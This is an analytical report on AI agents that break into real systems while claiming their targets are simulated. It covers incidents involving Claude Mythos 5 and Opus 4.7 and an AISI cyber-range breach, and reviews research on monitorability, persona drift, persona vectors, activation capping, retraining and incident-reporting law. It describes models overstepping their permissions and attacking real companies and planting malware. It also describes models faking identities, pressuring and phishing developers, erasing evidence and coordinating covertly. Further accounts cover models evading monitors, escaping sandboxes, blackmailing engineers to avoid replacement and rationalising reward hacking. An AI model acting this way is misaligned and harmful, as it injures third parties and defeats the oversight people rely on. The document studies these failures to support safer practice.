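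In the experiment that produced the 100% figure, the researchers supplied the conclusion themselves, and models tend to act in line with text they appear to have written, as Jaipersaud and Creager found when they inserted a choice on a model's behalf. The experiment shows that accepting the truth would have been enough to stop this model, but not that the model would have accepted it. With the original evidence, the model backed off in only about one rerun in eighteen.

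The lack of a way out seems to have contributed to the model's wrong conclusion. In another experiment, the instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In runs started from the point where it lost its target, it always gave up within four turns. In runs started from the later point where it had deliberated about the internet, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. So the model was less likely to quit once it had begun to construct a theory that allowed it to continue. In runs where all the evidence was unambiguous, it never attacked the real targets, but it always went looking for simulated ones.

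It was also more candid than Mythos 5. When researchers pointed out that it had accepted signs of a simulation and explained away signs of the real internet, it conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% it went on to conclude that the environment was real. The question was leading, though, so the agreement is less impressive. When they asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain the target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target wasn't real or by narrowing what it planned to do.

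This model's excuse therefore contains a genuine mistake, but not an innocent one. Its reasoning addressed the right question with relevant evidence, but applied a standard that favored continuing.

### Claude Opus 4.7

The simulation excuse does not explain what Opus 4.7 did. When researchers stopped the recorded session and asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time, and 75% of the time it said it had permission to access the system. It inferred that the exercise's organizers had made an arrangement with a real company, since the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name.

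The model wasn't very confident in this theory. When it had to divide its probability among three explanations of what it was attacking, it gave an average of 47% to a real company cooperating with the organizers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. In reruns of key moments, its reasoning included questions about who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

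Resampling shows which fact mattered:

| What the researchers added to the session | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | about 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | about 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

These rates include fairly mild conduct, such as reading public pages. The model did something more intrusive in about 21% of runs without any changes and about 2% of runs with the banner.

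When researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorized the attack and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had gone beyond its permission. It resembles a removal crew that knows the furniture is real but empties the wrong house because it checked only the name on the door, not the address. An engineer who tested only whether the target seemed real would have missed how responsive the model was to questions about permission. That test would have shown a difference of two points, and the engineer might have called the model indifferent.

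### Why the verdicts differ

Someone could argue that Opus 4.7 deserves the harshest judgment. It knew it was attacking a real company, while Mythos 5 at least maintained that its target wasn't real. Anthropic also considered Opus 4.7's incident, which exposed several hundred rows of live data, the most serious in impact.

The answer depends on whether we are judging the damage done or what the model is likely to do next. Opus 4.7 did more damage, but a clear prohibition was enough to stop it. The internal research model had to accept that its target was real before it would stop, and it seldom accepted this without help. Mythos 5 could write that its target might be real and still continue at the same rate, and reminding it of its limits worked for only a few turns. Ordinary warnings are therefore least reliable with Mythos 5, and Anthropic also rates its session as the most worrying of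 the three.

In mitigation, Anthropic says that in all four incidents the models kept to the exercise they had been given, never worked with other agents and never tried to conceal what they had done, and that some tried to stop. This is good evidence that the models had no lasting goal of their own, since an agent with such a goal would have reasons to hide it and to do things the exercise didn't call for.

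The openness counts for somewhat less in Mythos 5's case, because an agent that describes everything as a simulation has no obvious reason to hide anything. A narrow aim also does not limit the harm to the intended target, since none of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's code had any connection to its target.

Anthropic also considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, but its own follow-up tests partly undercut this. The tests used simulated software and data tasks that a model could finish only by testing or crossing the limits of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in about 60% of runs. The rate in real offices should be much lower, because the tests deliberately provoked the behavior, but the model evidently can behave this way outside a hacking exercise.

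### How far to trust the tests

Resampling starts in the middle of a session, so some of the harm in the reruns may come from the model continuing what it had already begun. Another Claude model made up the replies to the model's commands, and real systems may have replied differently. The 45% rate for Mythos 5 is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would attack from a fresh start. The rate hardly changed between conditions, and this finding is more reliable because those conditions shared the same flaws.

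The same reasoning applies to the automated graders that classified most of the answers. A grader that is too strict will usually be too strict with both the edited and unedited sessions, so Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

How the model acted when the evidence changed is more informative here than another statement from it, because the dispute is about whether its written reasoning is honest, and its answers changed with the wording of the question. Anthropic trusts models' written reasoning and answers most because researchers have the most experience with them, which is sensible for most purposes. The excuse also misled an automated monitor, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

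The verdicts also rest on only three sessions. Anthropic examined one each from Mythos 5 and the internal research model, and the most aggressive of Opus 4.7's four. Thousands of reruns from one session can show what drove the model's behavior there, but not how it behaves elsewhere. The verdict on Mythos 5 is better supported than the other two because AISI ran separate replications.

Anthropic was investigating its own models, and outsiders can check only part of its work. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, access to the transcripts and to employees for an initial eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published findings on the four incidents. METR's October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,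 Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report, so it can't confirm or correct the account of the break-ins.

### When models write less of their reasoning down

Anthropic's researchers knew which excuse to test because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written it down. Future investigators may have less evidence of this kind. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people follow what an AI agent is doing are weakening. According to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

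One measure of a model's unwritten reasoning is the difficulty of the mathematics problems it can solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Deciding whether a website is real may well take less thought than a 40-minute problem, so a model with this ability could do it without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

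Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers instruct them to. They still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words, which is somewhat reassuring for sessions as long as the break-ins. The tests covered only models that were explicitly instructed to do this, and AISI gave no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use.

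In another experiment, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of the total:

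0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

In 96% of runs of a separate test, the same model considered whether it was in an evaluation. This is reasonable for a model that people test constantly, and it isn't the same as concluding that nothing is real. But it means that the thought behind the simulation excuse is nearly always present, in honest and biased sessions alike, so an investigator learns very little from finding it in a transcript.

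OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect the trend to continue. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing out their steps, and later training can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but together they indicate that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

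Investigators could still edit the evidence in a recorded session and count what the model does, since this doesn't require reading its thoughts. But they would have to guess which facts to edit. Opus 4.7's reasoning indicated that it regarded the real company as part of the exercise, which led the researchers to the question of permission. Without that clue, they might have added the registration record, seen the rate barely move from 69%, and never tried the banner.

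## How the label changes the repair

Without the banner test, Anthropic's researchers might also have chosen the wrong repair for Opus 4.7. They might have given it stronger evidence that the company was real, when it needed a clear list of forbidden systems. People can disconnect an agent without knowing why it misbehaved, but a repair has to change the cause. The cause therefore matters more for the repair than for any other part of the response.

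The word "role-play" narrows the search for that cause but doesn't finish it, because the four kinds of persona-driven action need different repairs:

| What happened | Repair to try first | How the repair can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Someone assigned the role | Rewrite or delete the instructions | The agent's notes and files preserve the old goal |
| The model drifted into a character | Restart the session or hold the model near its default character | The limits suit some languages and uses but not others |
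| Training built the character in | Retrain the model | The character returns in situations that resemble the original training |
| The model stated that its targets weren't real | Isolate the agent and correct the facts | The model explains the corrected facts away |

### Rewriting the instructions

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments on the social network X and sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized a few days later. It said that an update had exposed the bot to outdated instructions for 16 hours, and that its engineers had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI removed the outdated code and kept the underlying model in service.

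This repair was easy and based on a sensible test. But the lines xAI blamed were fairly mild, much like those in MJ Rathbun's personality file, and if an instruction to be blunt led the model to praise Hitler, part of the cause was in the model itself. Grok was also only writing posts, whereas an agent with tools can leave behind notes and files that affect later sessions.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a bad goal after the instructions that created it are gone. In one of its 20 scenarios, the first session's instructions led the agent to treat a team's wiki folder as a security risk that it should delete. The folder wasn't available in that session, and the agent had no permission to delete anything, so it wrote itself a note. In a later session with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, the agent read the note,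 found the folder and deleted the team's only copy of its operating manuals.

When the first session's prompt stated the bad goal outright, the agent carried it out in the later session in 58% of runs. When the prompt described only what the agent valued, for instance that its continued operation was essential to its users, the rate was 18%. In control runs, where the first session had a neutral prompt, no agent pursued the goal. The bad prompt therefore explains all of the harm, but deleting it after the first session would not have prevented that harm.

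The notes could keep influencing the agent across many sessions. The researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two, and in five of the eight tests where those sessions added many notes of their own, the agent still acted on the old goal about as often as at the start. In the tests with the most harmful goals, it stopped, in two cases because a later session recognized the note as suspicious. Changing the model didn't reliably help either. In a scenario about an agent copying itself to an outside computer, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on its own notes in one run out of eight, but on notes left by the weaker GPT-5 Mini in five. A company that replaced a faulty model with a better one could therefore pass the fault to the replacement.

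Das and colleagues also tried two defenses on a common set of models and scenarios. An AI auditor that screened each note reduced the rate from 71% to 34%. It was much better at catching openly harmful goals than subtler ones, such as rewording a user's emails without permission, which can look like normal office policy in a note. Removing the memory tool reduced the rate to 11%. Some cases remained because agents wrote the goal into ordinary files instead.

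The researchers used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behavior, so these rates show what a bad prompt can do and shouldn't be read as estimates for ordinary products. Still, besides deleting Victor Hale's instructions, the course company should restore the agent's memory and files from a copy made before the persona existed, and keep the later versions for investigators.

### Holding a model to its usual character

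When a model has drifted into a character, there is no role description to delete. Ending the session is the obvious repair for a chatbot, but an agent partway through a long job may need to continue. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. This weakens the earlier expectation that coding keeps a model close to the Assistant. Compaction didn't reliably reset the drift. A prompt that anchored the models in their usual role moved all 23 back toward the Assistant's normal manner.

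But prompts can stop working, as the reminder about permitted systems did with Mythos 5 after three turns. Some researchers therefore try to correct the character inside the model.

#### Persona vectors

A language model represents text as a long list of numbers at each layer of its network. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where moving in a particular direction may correspond to showing more of some trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find such directions. Researchers name and describe a trait, such as evil, and an automated system writes prompts that elicit it and prompts that elicit its opposite. The researchers then average the model's lists of numbers over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other to get the persona vector.

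The researchers tested whether the vector controls the trait by adding it to the model's activity as it writes, which they call steering. Adding the "evil" vector made the models talk about unethical acts. The vector also becomes active before the model starts its answer, so it can serve as an early warning.

Steering can also work as a repair. After training had given a model a bad trait, subtracting the trait's vector suppressed it but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during that training worked better. Because the researchers were already supplying the "evil" needed to fit the data, training did less to build the trait into the model, and the model lost little or no capability. They compare this to a vaccine. Like a vaccine, it has to come before the problem, so a developer who discovers a bad character after release can use it only by training the model again. The vectors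 can then also help identify which training examples to leave out. The tests used two small open models, so the method may be harder to apply to the largest ones.

#### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues applied the same kind of subtraction to the Assistant as a whole. They had models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, using five prompts per role. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over the answers in which it fully played the part. They then subtracted the average across the roles from the ordinary Assistant's average activity. The result is the *assistant axis*, the direction they used to measure drift.

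Their repair, *activation capping*, sets a minimum position on this axis. At each chosen layer, it changes the model's activity *h* to

h′ = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activity lies toward the Assistant end, and τ is the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 10. If the activity is at 12, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If it is at 7, the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, and the formula moves the activity three units toward the Assistant. A model that is already behaving like the Assistant is left alone.

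Lu and colleagues set the minimum at about the average position of an ordinary Assistant answer. In tests with prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful help, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one conversation, when a user told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who facilitates insider trading, the capped model still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. The course company wanted roughly the same from Hale, who was supposed to be convincing without making real threats.

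But about two in five of the harmful responses remained, which would be far too many for an agent with a working email account. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't do it. The researchers didn't test frontier models or models in reasoning mode, and an agent that reasons for hours might respond differently.

The cap may also need separate settings for each language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the axis separately in 31 languages in the same Qwen model. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the Spanish axis scored 0.91 against the English one and the Swahili axis scored 0.38. Two separate English measurements scored 0.97 against each other. The model's ordinary answers were above the English minimum in English but below it in all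 30 other languages. An English cap would therefore keep altering normal conversations in those languages, most of all in the ones with little training text. The study didn't measure whether an English cap still prevents harm in Swahili, so a developer would have to test that before relying on it.

Capping can also miss the cause. *Social Priors* (2026) trained versions of the Qwen model on different descriptions of AI users, and all of them moved away from the Assistant along the axis. Capping this movement didn't change how strongly they endorsed the picture of the world they had been trained on, so the movement accompanied what they had learned but didn't sustain it.

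### Retraining a trained-in character

*Emergent misalignment* is misconduct that spreads from one narrow bad habit to other areas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

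The researchers examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model behave badly, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The bad training seems to have mostly made an existing character more prominent.

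If so, a little good training might be enough to restore the Assistant, and in this experiment it was. The researchers took a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code instead. After 35 steps, using about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

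This is the best evidence that repairing a trained-in character can take little effort. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice mainly stopped the misconduct from spreading and did less to correct the original habit. Some other kinds of misconduct hadn't fully returned to normal levels after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues warn that their result covers only this type of misalignment. They also found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight but scored zero on the main misalignment test, so a developer who relied on that test would have found nothing to repair.

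*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It examined three common remedies: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, retraining afterwards on good conversations, and explicitly requesting the bad behavior during training so that the model doesn't learn it as part of its own character. After each remedy, models passed standard tests but could still misbehave as broadly as untreated ones when prompts resembled the original training. If training had made the course company's agent ruthless in negotiations, a retrained version might answer general questions politely but still threaten suppliers who haggled.

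### Stories about evil AI

The best-known trained-in character is the AI that blackmails an engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic has blamed this behavior on fiction and online commentary that portray AI as evil and eager to preserve itself, Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company added that its later training "wasn't making it worse—but it also wasn't making it better".

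Kutasov and colleagues explain how this could happen. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat without tools, so it didn't cover a test in which the model had access to a company's email account and faced a threat of replacement. In their view, the model then fell back on the kind of drama it had learned from stories in pretraining.

Some direct evidence supports the part about stories. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. More text about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while more text about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

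Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found internal features that cause misconduct in four open models, then searched a million web documents for text that activates them and found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Training finished models on AI-written questions and answers based on this material reliably made them misbehave, but training them on the human-written documents themselves did not. Stories may matter more during pretraining, or the questions and answers may have more effect because they show an assistant behaving badly rather than a villain in a novel. Either way, a developer can't assume that removing science fiction from the training data would remove the character.

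#### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first wrote thousands of scenarios much like their tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When they used answers that also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%.

Training on scenarios so close to the test can remove the warning sign and leave the underlying fault. The researchers therefore wrote a very different set of examples, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. A much smaller amount of this text brought the rate down to about 1%. This result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have, the rate was 19%.

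They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which reduced blackmail from 65% of runs to 19%. None of the stories was about blackmail, so the training probably changed how the model expects an AI to behave. But good stories could reduce blackmail even if bad stories hadn't caused it, so this result is weaker evidence for the explanation than the experiment by Tice and colleagues. At 19%, the model still needs further repair before anyone gives it a real email account.

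### Rewards that work against a good character

A developer can teach a model good character and then undermine it by rewarding the wrong behavior. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model. They trained it to follow a constitution that included rules to avoid harm and never cheat on an evaluation. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems.

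The trained character slowed the damage but didn't prevent it. Halfway through training, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of the rewritten requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same rewards. By the end, the two rates were about equal. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on other prompts held the final rate to 65%, and reminding the model of its rules afterwards didn't restore its earlier behavior.

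The character also changed how the model justified its answers. When it gave a harmful answer, it first argued 92% of the time that its rules didn't apply, for instance because an improvised knife is "just a small weapon". The model without character training did this 34% of the time. In similar experiments that rewarded cheating on code, the character-trained models also learned to cheat, and automated monitors caught fewer of their cheats on one of two sets of coding tasks. But these models still cheated about half as often as the original on written tasks unlike the training.

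This experiment used deliberately artificial rewards, and one small model is a weak basis for conclusions about larger ones. But the result suggests why a well-behaved Assistant might produce elaborate excuses. If training teaches a model both to follow its rules and to finish tasks in ways that break them, it can do both by arguing that the rules don't apply.

### Mythos 5 as a test of the repair

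Claude Mythos 5 made excuses of this sort when it attacked real systems during a hacking exercise. The easiest repair was to close the network connection, and Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But isolation can't repair an agent that needs internet access to do its job, and correcting the facts stopped Mythos 5 only when the correction was unmistakable.

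Anthropic examined the model's training and found no single cause. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 had justified reckless or dishonest conduct by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes came from computer tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. In one task, the model decided to pay for a ticket with a coworker's card because it was in a sandbox anyway. The surroundings really were simulated, so training may have taught the model that this was a safe assumption. But such episodes became rarer as training continued, which is evidence against the rewards having steadily encouraged them.

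#### The training that Anthropic left out

Anthropic had another remedy before it released Mythos 5. Its *alignment environments* are training tasks that teach a model to respect limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around it. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable and partly because weak evidence suggested the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake.

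A later experiment suggests that more alignment environments could have reduced biased reasoning further. Anthropic compared the released model with a version trained from the same midway point on more of these environments. A grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The mean was 5.2 at the midway point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version with more environments, which improved roughly twice as much. The released model was also penalized during training for asking unnecessary questions, which may explain some of the gap.

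A lower score for biased reasoning doesn't guarantee less harm. In its simulated replicas of the hacking exercise, which had no permitted solution, Anthropic also counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system:

| Model | Runs with severe harm |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
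| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |

Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on biased reasoning but did severe harm in about a quarter as many runs. Anthropic reported no replica result for the version with more alignment environments, so the effect of those environments on actual harm is unknown. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 received further alignment training, but they also differ from Mythos 5 in other ways.

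The newer models were less likely to conclude that their surroundings were simulated, and when they did, they were less likely to do serious harm. In the sandbox tests, Mythos 5 tried to cross the limits in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. But when Anthropic placed Opus 5 at the point in the internal research model's session where the attack on neighboring systems began, it almost always continued the attack. An improvement in one situation may not carry over to another, even when both are hacking exercises.

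The absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. The newer models also did severe harm only when they said the exercise was simulated. Someone could reasonably excuse a model for attacking a company it correctly identified as fake. That excuse is less convincing for models that can't reliably tell real systems from simulated ones, because they would harm a real company if they guessed wrong. Retraining has reduced the fault considerably, but a model that still does severe harm in about a third of such runs is not ready to work unsupervised near real systems it might mistake for simulated ones.

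### When a cheap repair is enough

The course company can fix Hale with two sentences in a prompt if the prompt is the cause. To show this, it should test the agent with the new instructions while keeping the same supplier, email tool and Friday deadline. It should also run several later sessions with the memory and files that the repaired agent will use, since these may still affect its behavior after the prompt is fixed.

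The number of tests should depend on what the agent will be able to do. If *n* independent runs produce no threats, a common rule of thumb gives an upper limit for the true rate, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

After 20 clean runs, the rate of threats could still be as high as about 15%, or 60 threats among 400 suppliers. To be reasonably sure of no more than one threat in 400 emails, the company would need about 1,200 clean runs. If Hale will only write practice dialogues for students and has no email account, far fewer runs would be enough.

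If the threats continue under other roles, the developer has to repair the model and provide more evidence that the repair worked. Retraining can hide a character instead of removing it, so the developer should test the new model in negotiations like the original one and in situations that weren't used in the repair. The developer should also measure what the agent does with its tools, because a model can learn to give better answers about ethics without acting any better.

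If the agent believed it was in a simulation, the developer should add realistic evidence that the targets are real and count how often the agent stops. If it stops only after an explicit notice that they are real, correcting the prompt hasn't repaired it, because real suppliers don't send such notices.

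## How the label changes the urgency

The course company can run those 1,200 tests without hurrying, because Hale no longer has an email account. While the threats are still going out, the company has to act quickly to stop the agent, warn the people it has written to, and find out what else the agent might do. The role-play label is almost never a reason to delay stopping the agent or warning people. Once tests have confirmed the label, it can make the investigation smaller and less urgent.

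### Stopping, warning and investigating

Pausing an agent before anyone knows why it misbehaved is worthwhile whenever

p × L > c

where *p* is the probability that the agent will continue to do harm, *L* is the harm it would do before someone could establish the cause, and *c* is the cost of the pause. Suppose that an hour's pause costs the course company $100 in lost work. In that hour the agent would send 60 more threats, each costing its recipient $500 in legal advice and lost time, so *L* is $30,000. The pause is worth it if *p* is above 1 in 300. To leave the account connected, the engineer would have to be more than 99.6% sure that the threats had already stopped. Knowing that Hale is only a character can't provide that confidence while his instructions are still loaded.

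Pausing an agent can be disruptive, for example if it schedules operating rooms in a hospital. Staff should then look for a narrower way to stop the harm, such as blocking outgoing messages. They should be cautious because of the disruption, which would be the same whether the agent is playing a character or pursuing a goal.

The threats would not be urgent if Hale could only write them to invented suppliers in a practice dialogue, because *L* would then be close to zero. That setup is safe because the threats cannot reach real people, and somebody has to check this. The prompts in Anthropic's hacking exercises also ruled out internet access.

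Stopping an agent can be more urgent if it believes it is in a simulation. When a person threatens someone by mistake, the victim's protest will often end the threat. An agent that thinks its victims are bots may treat the protest as part of the exercise, so the company can't count on the supplier's reply to stop the agent.

Warnings matter because the people affected can often still protect themselves. The supplier needs to hear before Friday that the threat is false, or she may sign the contract. If an agent has entered a company's database, the company needs to change its passwords. Waiting until next week because of a reassuring theory about the agent's motives could do damage. Early theories are also unreliable. Almost seven weeks after it found the first break-ins, Anthropic revised its account of what its models had believed.

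The investigation is different because how widely the company should look depends on the cause. If the threats nearly disappear when the company removes the Hale persona, it needs to look for other agents with the same instructions, including any that have read Hale's notes. If the threats continue, it has to check every agent on the same model. Until the company has tested the model with and without Hale, "it was only role-play" is a guess, and the danger of guessing wrong is a reason to run the test soon.

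The company also has to check that its first measures worked. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face breach had for weeks used an internal software store as a message board to share login details and assign one another work. OpenAI rebuilt the system and deleted the board, but the agents re-created it another way and resumed working together.

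### How the UK's AI Security Institute responded in July 2026

On the morning of July 28, 2026, security monitoring at AISI flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The institute was running AI agents on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing how well an agent can hack. It had given the agents real internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

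Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they stopped all related evaluations, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5. To get its code accepted, it researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer. SC Media identifies the project as myNetwork and reports that Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent tried to discredit Demir from another fake account. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent rewrote the code's history to remove evidence, called the malicious part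 an accident, and timed further endorsements to look independent. The maintainer refused the code.

AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The actions included sending harmful files to real people and planting hidden instructions for other AI systems to find.

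Some agents also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts they had left behind. If staff had ended only the run that raised the alert, the remaining agents could still have used those accounts.

The agent invented contributors to finish its task and spent much of its time posing as them. The exercise was also fictional, so this could be called role-play, but the invented contributors don't explain the agent's conduct. A more plausible explanation is that it believed it was in a simulation. When AISI published its report on August 4, a week after it had ended the runs, it still couldn't be certain "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

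The smaller model that Anthropic uses to summarize Mythos 5's reasoning at one point refused to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. The Record reports that AISI took this as support for the view that the agent's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal is weaker evidence about whether the agent believed its targets were real, because a summarizer might refuse in the same way if the plan were aimed at imaginary people.

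Waiting for an explanation would have been dangerous, since the agent had already considered returning under a new identity after someone challenged it. Stopping it did little more than interrupt some of AISI's tests.

The serious delay came before the alert. The unsanctioned actions had started on July 25, and AISI had no monitoring designed to track the evaluation as it ran. Anthropic did not find the false homicide tip for 72 days, which shows the same weakness over a longer period. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring" and that the lack of it was the common failure in the summer's incidents.

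AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only an alert human prevented harm. Before publishing, it worked with GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with. Those users had reason to distrust the agents' files and messages regardless of what the agents believed.

The investigation took longer and covered more, which was right because the cause was still unknown. The Record reports that AISI began scanning about 40,000 samples from past evaluations for similar conduct. A narrower search might have been enough if the only fault had been in one prompt. In a number of runs, the prompt did wrongly lead the agent to think it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

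### What triggers a duty to report

Laws on AI incidents give companies little time to explain themselves, as the main deadlines in the table show. The deadlines for the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, come from BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The deadlines for California's SB 53 come from Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

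| Rule | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, up to 15 days for other serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
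| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred |
| White House statement of October 2026 | "Immediately" |

Most of these duties depend on harm, and a few provisions depend on context, such as whether the system was being tested, but none depends on whether the model was playing a character.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. In the wording DLA Piper (2025) quotes, it is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Frightening a supplier probably doesn't meet this definition, whether the agent threatened her while acting out a persona or in pursuit of a lasting goal.

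Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as some of those used in hiring and medicine, must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link." The provider must therefore report harm that its system probably caused, even if it doesn't know why. Until it has told the authorities, it also may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for role-play because the obvious repair, deleting the character's instructions, also destroys evidence.

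The agents in the summer's incidents ran on general-purpose models, and a separate provision, Article 55, requires reports of serious incidents involving those models. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) does not cover that duty, so the Code of Practice is the more useful guide. A report under the Code includes the chain of events, the harm and an analysis of the root cause. Companies send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This schedule suits claims about role-play, because a company can raise role-play as a possibility in an early report and confirm or withdraw the claim in a later one.

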